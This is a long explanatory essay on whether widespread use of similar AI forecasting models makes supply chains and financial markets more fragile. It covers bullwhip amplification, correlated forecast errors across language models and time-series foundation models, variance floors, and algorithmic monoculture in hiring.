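# Systemic fragility when many firms use similar AI forecasting and control models

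## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many firms now use software to forecast demand, prices or risk and to act on those forecasts by ordering stock, setting prices or trading. If firms in an industry use similar software, they may make the same mistakes at the same time, and the supply chains and markets that connect them may amplify those mistakes. The concern is systemic risk, the risk that a whole market or supply network stops working normally, rather than that one firm fails.

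Suppose twenty retailers buy the same electric fan from one factory. Each sells 100 fans a week and uses a similar AI system to decide its orders. Delivery takes four weeks, so each retailer keeps enough fans in stock and on order to cover five weeks of forecast sales, which is 500. Then a hot weekend raises each retailer's sales to 110 for the week, and all twenty systems forecast that sales will stay at that level. Five weeks of cover now means 550 fans, so each retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold and 50 more to reach the new target. The factory, which normally receives orders for 2,000 fans a week, receives orders for 3,200. A week later, sales and forecasts return to 100. Each retailer then needs only 50 fans to get back to its old target of 500, so the factory receives orders for 1,000.

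So a 10% rise in sales that lasted one week made the factory's orders jump 60% and then fall to half their normal level. If only one of the twenty systems had made the mistake, and the other nineteen retailers had ordered just enough to replace what they sold, first-week orders would have been 2,250.

This made-up case favours the claim by assuming that every system errs in the same direction, every retailer orders on the same day, and no manager checks the system's output against what they remember of the weather.

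### Forecasts and control rules

A planning system is software that uses data, such as recent sales, current stock and goods already on order, to make a forecast, here 110 fans a week. A control rule then uses the forecast and the firm's current state to choose an action, here ordering 160 fans. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, describe such a system at Ikea, where barcode sales records and inventory data together trigger the suppliers' automated ordering system.

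The control rule deserves as much attention as the forecast but gets much less. Sterman (2015) says in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that any ordering rule has to replace the goods the firm expects to sell, close the gap between actual and desired stock, and allow for goods ordered but not yet received. Two firms with identical forecasts of next month's sales can still differ on how fast to close the gap.

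That difference affects the factory's orders. If all twenty retailers make the same wrong forecast of 110, but their rule adds only a fifth of the missing 50 fans each week, each orders 120 and the factory receives orders for 2,400 instead of 3,200. If they all keep the original rule, but half of the systems correctly ignore the hot weekend, orders come to 2,700. Similar rules can also make firms act together when their forecasts disagree. Investment funds with different opinions of a share will sell it together if each has a rule to sell once the price has fallen by 10%.

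Inventory theory supports the distinction. The rule in the fan example, which orders enough each period to bring stock back up to a target, is called an "order-up-to policy". Petropoulos and colleagues report that this policy always makes orders more variable than demand if the firm forecasts with a moving average of past sales. If each week's demand is independent of the last and the firm uses the most accurate forecast available, orders under the same policy simply match demand. In that case, changing the forecast alone is enough to remove the bullwhip effect, the growth of order variability from the customer end of a supply chain to the factory end.

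Evidence that firms share forecasts therefore does not by itself show that they behave alike. Even if a survey found that every retailer in a country buys its forecasts from one vendor, their orders might not move together.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that similar AI systems make markets and supply chains less stable is really four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

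1. **Similar systems.** Many firms rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones, a situation that researchers call algorithmic monoculture.
2. **Correlated errors.** Because the systems are similar, their forecast errors tend to have the same sign at the same time.
3. **Simultaneous actions.** The firms act on the errors at about the same time and in the same direction.
4. **Amplification.** Delays in supply, or the effect of the firms' own trading on prices, turn the joint action into a swing larger than the original error.

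Counting providers gives a partial measure of how similar firms' systems are. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, note that the top four providers of financial risk management systems hold more than half of that market, and that thousands of companies use AI models traceable to a very small number of providers. But this measure is crude, because two firms can buy the same product and feed it different data. Conversely, the Bank of England's *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* found that models trained on the same data gave similar predictions even where their settings differed.

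Similar predictions are harmless when they are right. If fan sales are going to rise, all twenty retailers should forecast a rise. The claim therefore depends on similar *errors*, where an error is the forecast minus the actual result. Testing it requires two statistical terms, variance and correlation. Suppose one retailer's errors over four weeks are +10, −10, +10 and −10 fans. They average zero, and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Correlation measures how closely two series move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If a second retailer makes the same four errors, the correlation is +1, the combined error alternates between +20 and −20, and its variance is 400. If the second retailer's errors are +10, +10, −10 and −10 instead, they match the first retailer's in only half the weeks, so the correlation is zero and the variance of the combined error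 is 200. Each retailer's forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but the factory faces twice the variance when the errors are identical. Researchers have measured such correlations for real models, and the results differ by task and by model.

A shared error may not lead firms to take the same action, because they review their orders on different days, some have full warehouses or no cash, and staff sometimes overrule the software. Researchers can use records of orders and trades to measure how much of the error carries through to firms' actions. Economists call it herding when many participants take the same action at about the same time, either because they imitate one another or because they reason alike without observing one another. Similar planning systems mainly increase the risk of the second kind.

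Amplification in a supply chain depends heavily on lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. In the fan example, the lead time is four weeks. If the factory could deliver in one week, each retailer would need only two weeks of cover, the mistaken forecast would raise each target by 20 fans instead of 50, and the factory would receive orders for 2,600 fans instead of 3,200. The forecast error is the same size in both cases, but a firm with a longer lead time has to apply it to more weeks of stock at once.

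Markets have almost no lead time, but they do have price impact, the amount by which a given volume of trading moves the price. This can create a feedback loop in which falling prices trigger selling that pushes prices down further. Suppose a 1% fall in a share's price makes firms sell $100 million of it, and that selling lowers the price by another 0.5%. The feedback gain, the factor by which a deviation is multiplied on each pass through the loop, is 0.5. Further falls of 0.25%, 0.125% and so on bring the total decline to 2%. If twice as many firms follow the same selling rule, they sell $200 million for each 1% fall, the gain reaches 1, and the decline no longer dies away by itself. If the gain is above 1, each fall is larger than the one before.

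Supply chains also have feedback loops. Sterman describes a producer that cannot make enough for two competing retailers. Each retailer gets only a fraction of its order, so it has reason to order more than it wants to try to get a larger share. The inflated orders make the shortage look worse, which gives the retailers reason to inflate their orders further.

Amplification can occur without AI or similar software of any kind, so a glut or a crash does not prove that monoculture caused it. Testing the claim requires comparing the observed swing with the one that would have occurred if the same firms had used more varied systems.

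### Three origins of the worry

Amplification is the oldest part of the argument. In 1956 Jay Forrester, an engineer who had designed automatic control devices for the US Navy, joined the management school at MIT. Managers from General Electric's household appliance division asked him why their factories could not keep up in some months, even with overtime, while in others they wanted to lay off half their workers. Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, recounts what Forrester found in the company's records. Retail sales rose by 10%. Retailers ordered more to refill their stocks, then placed further orders during the weeks they waited for delivery. Distributors and wholesalers did the same, and orders at the factory jumped by 51%. When the goods arrived there was a glut, and production fell to 3% below its starting level.

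Forrester compared the company to a heating system whose thermostat responds late. The heating stays on after the room is warm enough, then the cooling stays on too long, so the temperature swings even though the weather outside is steady. He showed by hand calculation that General Electric's own ordering policies could make output swing even when consumer demand was constant. His book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) made the idea famous, though Lane (2022) points out in *Fons et origo* that Forrester's 1958 article in *Harvard Business Review* is the more correct source for the bullwhip effect. National statistics show the same pattern. In Sterman's figures for the United States from 1950 to 2013, the growth rate of materials production, which lies further from the consumer, varied about 1.5 times as much as that of consumer goods.

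The idea that similarity is itself a danger came from farming. In 1970 a new strain of fungus attacked American corn, most of which came from hybrid seed that shared an inherited trait that happened to make it highly vulnerable. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss at about 16% of the crop. The article disputes the usual moral, treating the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology and noting that it lasted a single year.

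The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) attributes crop vulnerability to a shared trait that exposes the plants to a particular pest or stress, rather than to uniformity itself. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus virtually destroyed them because they were all susceptible to it. By the same reasoning, firms with very different planning software could still fail together if all of it learned from the same faulty sales data. Sharing identical software exposes firms only to the faults that software has.

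Computer security researchers took up the comparison when almost every desktop ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that spare machines protect against random faults but do little against an attack that exploits a flaw present in all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm under ordinary conditions, without an attack. It modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates, each using either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under fairly mild conditions, each firm does best to choose the algorithm, yet the two together hire worse people on average than if both had relied on their own judgement. This is because the firm that hires second chooses from what remains of a ranking its rival has already used, instead of using an independent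 ranking. The result concerns choosing from a list and carries over to forecasting only by analogy.

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, applied this concern to AI in finance. Gary Gensler was then at MIT and later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, which fits large neural networks to data, could make the financial system more uniform and interconnected while leaving gaps in regulation. On correlated errors, they wrote that "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions" (quoted in Vereckey, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*). They also worried that standardised chatbots giving investment advice might steer clients across a whole asset class in the same direction. In the abstract they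 say only that deep learning "may" make the financial system fragile, but they conclude that it "is likely to increase systemic risks" (quoted in Axios, *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis*, 2023).

Officials are still discussing the matter. At the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session Four* (2026), held in May, one speaker addressed what the use of large language models implies for herding and financial stability.

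### The case for steadier markets

Similar systems might equally well reduce instability. In the fan example, if the shared system had correctly interpreted the hot weekend, all twenty retailers would have ordered 110 fans and the factory would have seen only a 10% rise in orders. Twenty managers guessing separately might have done much worse. Gensler and Bailey themselves credit deep learning with new predictive power and opportunities to reduce risk.

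Supply chain research supports this view. In a traditional chain, each stage sees only the orders of the stage below it, and the bullwhip effect compounds from stage to stage. Petropoulos and colleagues report that when every stage sees the final customers' demand, variability grows linearly up the chain instead of geometrically. If the supplier manages the retailer's stock, the two stages can act as one, and the amplification between them effectively disappears. But these gains come from a firm sharing data with its own suppliers. If twenty competitors share a model instead, the factory could still know just as little about customers' demand.

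In finance, too, some argue that AI may make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this argument holds only if markets are perfect. That reply seems too quick, because a better forecast can also steady an imperfect market, provided the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independent opinions.

Some experimental evidence also supports the optimists. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of human investors. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do, which could mean fewer price bubbles. They did herd when the instructions explicitly guided them towards maximising profit. But the experiment concerns imitation, and investors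 who never imitate anyone can still make the same mistake if they all use the same model to interpret the news.

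## Where shared forecast errors come from and how large they are

Twenty retailers can all overestimate next week's fan sales even if they use different software and don't copy one another, because their systems may have learned from the same records or may use the same weather forecast each morning. The source of a shared error matters because a remedy for one source may do nothing about another. For example, a retailer that switches vendors may still get the same weather data.

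### Five sources of shared error

The most obvious source of shared forecast errors is a common vendor or model. Feeding the same product different data makes firms' errors less alike, and using different vendors should reduce the similarity further. But different brands may use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, both failed on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

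Models that different companies build separately can make similar errors if their training data overlaps. Suppose the main public record of household-goods sales covers ten cool summers. Every model trained on it will learn that fan sales rise only a little in July and will forecast too low in a hot year. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested different types of model trained on the same data and found that every pair had positively correlated errors. Models that shared only some of their inputs also had correlated errors when the shared inputs were good predictors of the outcome.

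Live inputs are the data a system reads on the day it makes a forecast. Two grocers with unrelated software may both use forecasts from the national weather service. If the service predicts a hot weekend and it rains, both will stock too much ice cream. Trading systems that read the same news agency can likewise make the same error if a report is wrong.

Developers also tend to train their models to minimise the same measure of error, and the choice of measure affects which way the forecasts err. Suppose a spare part sells in 30% of weeks, five units at a time on average. Mean sales are 1.5 a week, but in most weeks nobody buys one, so a model that minimises the average absolute error will forecast zero every time. Firms that treat that zero as expected demand will all run out. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated demand of this kind and found that Google's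 forecasting model TimesFM-3, whose main output is the median, did no better than simple benchmarks. A firm can avoid running out this way by stocking up to a higher estimate, such as the level that sales will exceed in only one week in ten, but whether it does so depends on its control rule.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect, in which the error measures most commonly used in training favour a forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a supermarket may or may not repeat a promotion, so that sales will be either 100 or 200. A model trained with these measures tends to forecast about 150, so all such models forecast too high if sales are 100 and too low if they are 200. The effect was much weaker in models trained to choose among separate ranges of values, as a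 language model chooses among words.

Finally, an event may lie outside everyone's data. In early 2020, no retailer's recent sales history contained a lockdown. Many teams published forecasts of the pandemic as it unfolded, and these show how such an event affects errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The models fell into a few families. Errors often correlated above 0.95 within a family, but correlations between families were much weaker or negative, so the forecasts did not all err in the same direction. Still, combining the hub's 28 models improved accuracy by only 34%, whereas independent, unbiased errors would have allowed 97%.

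### Measuring errors rather than agreement

The rate at which two forecasting models agree overstates how much error they share. If each model answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance.

Researchers have two ways to correct for this in multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. With three wrong options, random choices would coincide a third of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing formula that takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible:

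(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models above matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

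The usual way to measure shared error in numerical forecasts is to correlate the forecasts' errors, or residuals. Residuals exclude what the models predicted correctly, but they still include variation that nobody could have predicted. If two people each put the chance of heads at 50%, neither has made a mistake, but their errors are identical on every toss (50 points too low for heads and 50 too high for tails), so the correlation is +1.

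For the factory that supplies the twenty retailers, a shared surprise is as bad as a shared mistake, because either way the retailers' orders are wrong in the same direction. But a surprise that twenty different systems would also have missed is not a reason to avoid similar ones. A high correlation between forecast errors therefore shows that firms could err together. To show that similar software is the reason, researchers also need to know how correlated the errors of more varied forecasters would have been for the same outcomes.

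### What the tests of language models found

Kim and colleagues found high correlations in all three of their datasets. Among the 71 models above, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 mostly smaller models that anyone can download, tested on 12,032 questions with more answer options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get residuals. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the residuals correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one unusual human rating shifts every model's residual in the same direction.

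Among the 349 downloadable models, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same underlying design raised it by about 8. Among the 71 models, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation (a typical gap between models) more accurate than average, but by only 2 when they had the same developer. Firms that each buy the best model available may therefore end up with similar errors, even if they buy from different developers.

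Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own similarity measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, attribute much more of the agreement between models to difficulty. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates would predict. For 72 models from the same public test that supplied the group of 71, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Among 451 mostly downloadable models, some correlation remained, in clusters that seemed to match the models'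 developers.

Their method can also miss monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent, because the method treated any mistake they all made as a sign of a hard question. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the low figure for the 72 models means that the models err independently or that all 72 are too alike for the method to detect shared errors.

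Faulty answer keys can make correct answers look like shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample had got wrong according to the answer key. In a few cases, almost every model had chosen the same option and was marked wrong only because the key was faulty.

### Forecasts of events and share prices

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting more directly than multiple-choice tests do. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The questions had already been settled, so the models might have seen some of the answers in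 training, but leaving out 154 questions suspected of this barely changed the result.

All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A constant bias like this doesn't affect a correlation, but it would push many firms in the same direction.

Some of the 0.77 correlation may come from outcomes that would have surprised any forecaster. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions. The Metaculus crowd is a better comparison because it forecast the same questions. The crowd, which could follow the news, had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

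Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the LLMs' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. This is only weak evidence that the errors don't spread to people, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, who may be less inclined than most people to defer to a chatbot.

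A third result suggests that people influenced the models instead. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases already correlated with the models' biases across five topics (0.87). For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from human writing. With only five topics, the pattern could be a coincidence, but if Spiro is right, a firm that replaces its planners with an LLM may keep their common bias and lose the differences between them.

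McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, had eight LLMs from American, Canadian, French and Chinese companies predict the prices of nine shares and two index funds, from one day to one year ahead. The average correlation was positive for every pair of models and lowest, at 0.27, between Claude and Mistral. For one-day predictions, the median correlation was above 0.8 for every pair. McClellan warns that funds run by such models could all buy or sell at the same time.

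The experiment does not establish that the models make the same errors. It correlated their predictions rather than their errors and did not check accuracy, so the models may have agreed because they were right. Every prediction was for a date in the past, so the models may have reproduced some prices from their training data. They also all received the same earlier price and the same four economic indicators, whereas competing funds pay for different data. Even with identical inputs, Mistral's predictions for three months ahead tended to move in the opposite direction to the other models' predictions.

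### Forecasters trained on many time series

Demand planning usually starts from past sales, and developers now offer pretrained time-series forecasters for such data. These are foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. A retailer can enter two years of weekly fan sales and get a forecast immediately, without training its own model.

These forecasting models have much of their training in common. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that Amazon's Chronos-2 was trained partly on the training portion of GIFT-Eval, a public collection of time series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory list the same collection among the training data of TimesFM-3. Timer-S1's training data include the collections used for the first Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai. Most developers also add artificial series. Datadog's Toto is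 more distinctive, because about three quarters of its data are the company's private measurements of computer systems. Five of the nine models that Laglil and colleagues compare are trained to minimise the same measure of error.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory found a clear case of shared error. They generated series that grow and then level off, as sales of a new product often do, and used three foundation models to forecast them 25 to 48 steps ahead. All three models predicted a decline, but the true level stayed flat.

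Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, ran six pretrained forecasters on weather, electricity use, share prices and commodity prices. In each area, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.86 and 0.94. The six include two versions of TimesFM and two of Chronos, which probably raises these averages a little.

For shares and commodities, a figure that high is close to inevitable. Prices move almost at random over a few days, so every sensible forecast stays near today's price and misses by roughly the amount the price then moves. For weather and electricity, the pretrained models shared avoidable errors because they all used only past numbers. Das and colleagues also had an LLM make forecasts from past values together with dated reports of events, and its errors correlated with those of the pretrained models at only 0.31 to 0.51. Combining the two kinds of forecast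 cut the error on weather by 26% compared with the best pretrained model. Adding a new source of information made the forecasts more varied than switching between pretrained models did.

Forecast errors are also correlated in hospital data. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) compares forecasts of intensive-care patients' measurements in five databases. The errors of two pretrained forecasters correlated at 0.91. The errors of seven models trained on intensive-care data correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.95, so building models for the purpose did not make their errors more independent. Simply repeating the last measurement produced errors that correlated with the other models' at 0.77 to 0.90. Much of the correlation must therefore come from unpredictable changes in the patients, which every method misses.

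Models may also become more alike in which series they forecast poorly as they forecast further ahead. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) compares how poorly each model forecasts 120 economic series, judged by the size of the errors and not their direction. Moirai and Chronos did poorly on much the same series. A conventional statistical model did poorly on different ones when forecasting one step ahead, but by six steps nearly every model did poorly on the same series. If demand behaves similarly, mixing old and new methods will help least where lead times are long.

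### From test data to firms

None of these studies measured the errors of demand forecasts that competing firms used to place orders. The Covid hub is the closest match because its forecasts were made live, but its teams were predicting infections and weren't ordering stock.

Correlations around 0.9 probably overstate the problem for supply chains. In those tests every model forecast the same series, whereas retailers each forecast their own sales, which are only partly correlated. Firms can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on their own records. Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy. It might also make firms' forecasts more varied, but they did not test that. Finance has less protection of this kind because competing funds forecast the same prices.

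The danger also depends on how many firms use such systems and how few suppliers they have, but the figures on both are poor. McClellan, citing a 2024 article, says that more than half of companies with over 5,000 employees already use AI of this sort. That figure is of little use for judging how many use it for planning, because a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose software orders stock. Cecchetti and colleagues give the market share of the top four suppliers, but only for financial risk management systems. A model's high rank in published tests doesn't mean that firms are using it, either. Google's developers report that TimesFM-3 leads three public benchmarks, but its licence forbids commercial use.

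## Why shared errors do not average out

If one retailer orders 10 fans too many and another orders 10 too few, the factory that supplies both receives the right total. With a hundred retailers whose errors are unrelated, most errors cancel this way, and the factory gets fairly steady orders even if every retailer forecasts badly. The more correlated the errors are, the less they cancel.

### The variance floor

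Suppose N firms of equal size each make a forecast error with variance s², and the errors of any two firms have correlation r. The variance of the total error has two parts. Each firm contributes its own variance, s², and each firm paired with each other firm contributes r s², because errors that move together add up. There are N firms and N(N − 1) such pairings. Turning the total into an average means dividing by N, which divides the variance by N²:

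variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The first term shrinks as the number of firms, N, grows. The second term, r s², does not depend on N, so it is the variance floor however many firms there are.

Suppose 100 firms forecast independently, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, roughly the size of a typical error) of 10 fans. The variance of their average error is 100/100, so its standard deviation is 1 fan. If all 100 then adopt a better model that cuts each firm's standard deviation to 8 but makes their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average becomes 0.32 from independent errors plus 32 from shared errors, for a standard deviation of about 5.7. Each firm's typical error has fallen by a fifth, but the typical error in the average has grown almost sixfold. Averaging these 100 forecasts reduces error about as much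 as averaging two independent ones would. Adding more firms would hardly help, because the shared errors alone give a standard deviation of 5.66.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on assuming that the firms started out independent, but human planners read the same weather reports and trade press. If their errors had correlated at 0.2, within the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, the average error would already have been 4.6, and the new model would have raised it by only a quarter. At 0.4 it would have been 6.4, and the new model would have steadied the factory's orders. When there are many firms, the average error rises only if r s² rises, which in this example requires the new correlation to be more than about 1.6 times the old one.

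Independent errors also cancel less when a few firms dominate. If one retailer makes half of all purchases and 99 others share the rest equally, independent errors of 10% put the total off by about 5%, compared with 1% for a hundred equal firms. A concentrated industry therefore loses less cancellation when its firms start making the same errors. The formula also leaves out constant bias, which never cancels.

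Shared training data can also create a minimum level of error that averaging can't remove. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often models that sort cases into two classes all get the same case wrong. If three models each learn from their own independent data and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a case, all three will misjudge it 0.8% of the time. If they learn from one dataset, the outcome depends on where the error comes from. Some errors come from random choices during training, and retraining with new random choices can remove them.

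Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one week in 100 combines a heatwave with a school holiday, and the only sales record covers 100 weeks. If such weeks occur independently, there is a 37% chance that the record contains none. In that case, every model trained on it lacks the same evidence, however many models there are. A record of 500 weeks would cut that chance to below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for gaps of this kind, training more models on the same data is generally no substitute for more data.

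### How a better algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

In the example of the 100 firms, the factory suffers while the firms forecast better. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, sharing a more accurate algorithm can also harm the two firms that use it. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own evaluators make independent errors, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

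A made-up case shows how the harm arises. Suppose three candidates, Ada, Ben and Cleo, are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the firms' own evaluators, so the correct ranking is twice as likely as one with a single pair reversed. It is 2.2 for the algorithm, which is therefore slightly more accurate.

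If both firms switch from their own evaluators to the algorithm, the average value of the first person hired rises from 71.4 to 73.9. But the second firm now hires the second person on the same list, and the average value of its hire falls from 52.7 to 50. The combined average falls from 124.1 to 123.9.

Neither firm can do better by going back to its own evaluator. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire before the firm knows whether it will hire first.

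| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 61.9 each, when they could have had 62.1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival has used. The other condition is that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

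The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm gradually improves, that firm reaches a point where it is indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at this point, each gets the same payoff as it would from using its own evaluator against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, that is less than each would get if both used evaluators. A tiny further improvement makes each firm strictly prefer the algorithm, but still leaves both worse off than if both used evaluators.

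If the algorithm improves much further, the harm disappears. In the Ada, Ben and Cleo example, sharing does harm only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also mostly small. The loss is about 4% in one example with three candidates and about 0.2% in one with three firms. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing does no harm.

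*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms each choose their own source of advice, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of sources. This holds for any number of firms, provided that no candidate has negative value and each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If sources can be biased without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

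### From hiring to ordering and trading

A retailer choosing forecasting software, like an employer choosing a ranking of applicants, considers how well it will do itself and has little reason to count the effect on others. As in hiring, the harm also occurs in ordinary conditions, because the variance floor applies to orders every week.

The harm arises differently here than in hiring. Two firms can't hire the same person, so a shared ranking forces one of them down the list. But a retailer that orders 160 fans doesn't stop its rivals from ordering 160 each, so all of them can make the same mistake in full, and the factory bears the total. Likewise, any number of funds can sell the same stock on the same morning. The guarantee that at least half the value survives doesn't apply here either, because it counts only the value of the people hired. It leaves out a factory's costs from working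 overtime one month and standing idle the next.

Some markets lie in between, because firms can choose the same supplier but the supplier can't serve them all. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated such a market with fifty shippers run by LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each day for thirty days, every shipper ranked three trucking companies from a list of up to twenty. On the first day, the models from all three vendors most often ranked the same company first, and it attracted up to 76% of requests. It had room for only a few loads, so the other requests went to the shippers' second or third choices. Its price then rose, and shippers began to try cheap newcomers that had no customer ratings.

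In that market, crowding made the popular choice less attractive, which led shippers to spread out. Splitting them among the three vendors' models had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. Retailers and funds may not spread out in the same way, because shortages can lead retailers to inflate their orders and falling prices can lead funds to sell more.

### The case for one combined algorithm

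Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm will shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under any system, and the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. They also reject the complaints that a single algorithm gives applicants too little control over their prospects and makes the system too easy to game, because they find that varied algorithms can have similar effects.

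They take more seriously the objection that many independent evaluators together know more than one does. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that each had their own estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate set. But firms did better still when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, a combination of many models called an ensemble.

Hedden and Raghavan found a similar pattern in learning over time. A system that always picks whatever looks best may give up on a good option after a few unlucky results. Several separate systems are less likely to all make that mistake. In simulated hiring over 200 rounds, separate systems outperformed a single ordinary one, but a system that pooled all the firms' initial information chose better candidates than either.

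The argument for ensembles works well for orders. Suppose the 100 independent firms, each with a standard deviation of 10, average their forecasts and all use the result. Their errors are now perfectly correlated, but the factory is no worse off, because the error they share has a standard deviation of only 1, as the average of their separate errors did before. This holds as long as each firm's order rises in proportion to its forecast, because the total is then the same whether the firms average their forecasts first or the factory adds up their separate orders.

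An ensemble can't remove errors that its members share. If it combines 100 models whose errors have a standard deviation of 8 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, its own error still has a standard deviation of about 5.7. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical, because someone would have to reproduce the data collection and modelling behind every member. Competing retailers would also have to trust one another with their forecasts.

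An ensemble also does not help when firms act on a threshold. Suppose 100 funds each sell a stock once they expect it to lose more than 10%, and their separate estimates scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the average estimate rises from 9.9% to 10.1%, the number of funds that want to sell rises from about 49 to 51. If all the funds use the average, the number jumps from 0 to 100. The shared estimate is more accurate than most of the separate ones, but it makes every fund sell at the same time, when there may be few buyers.

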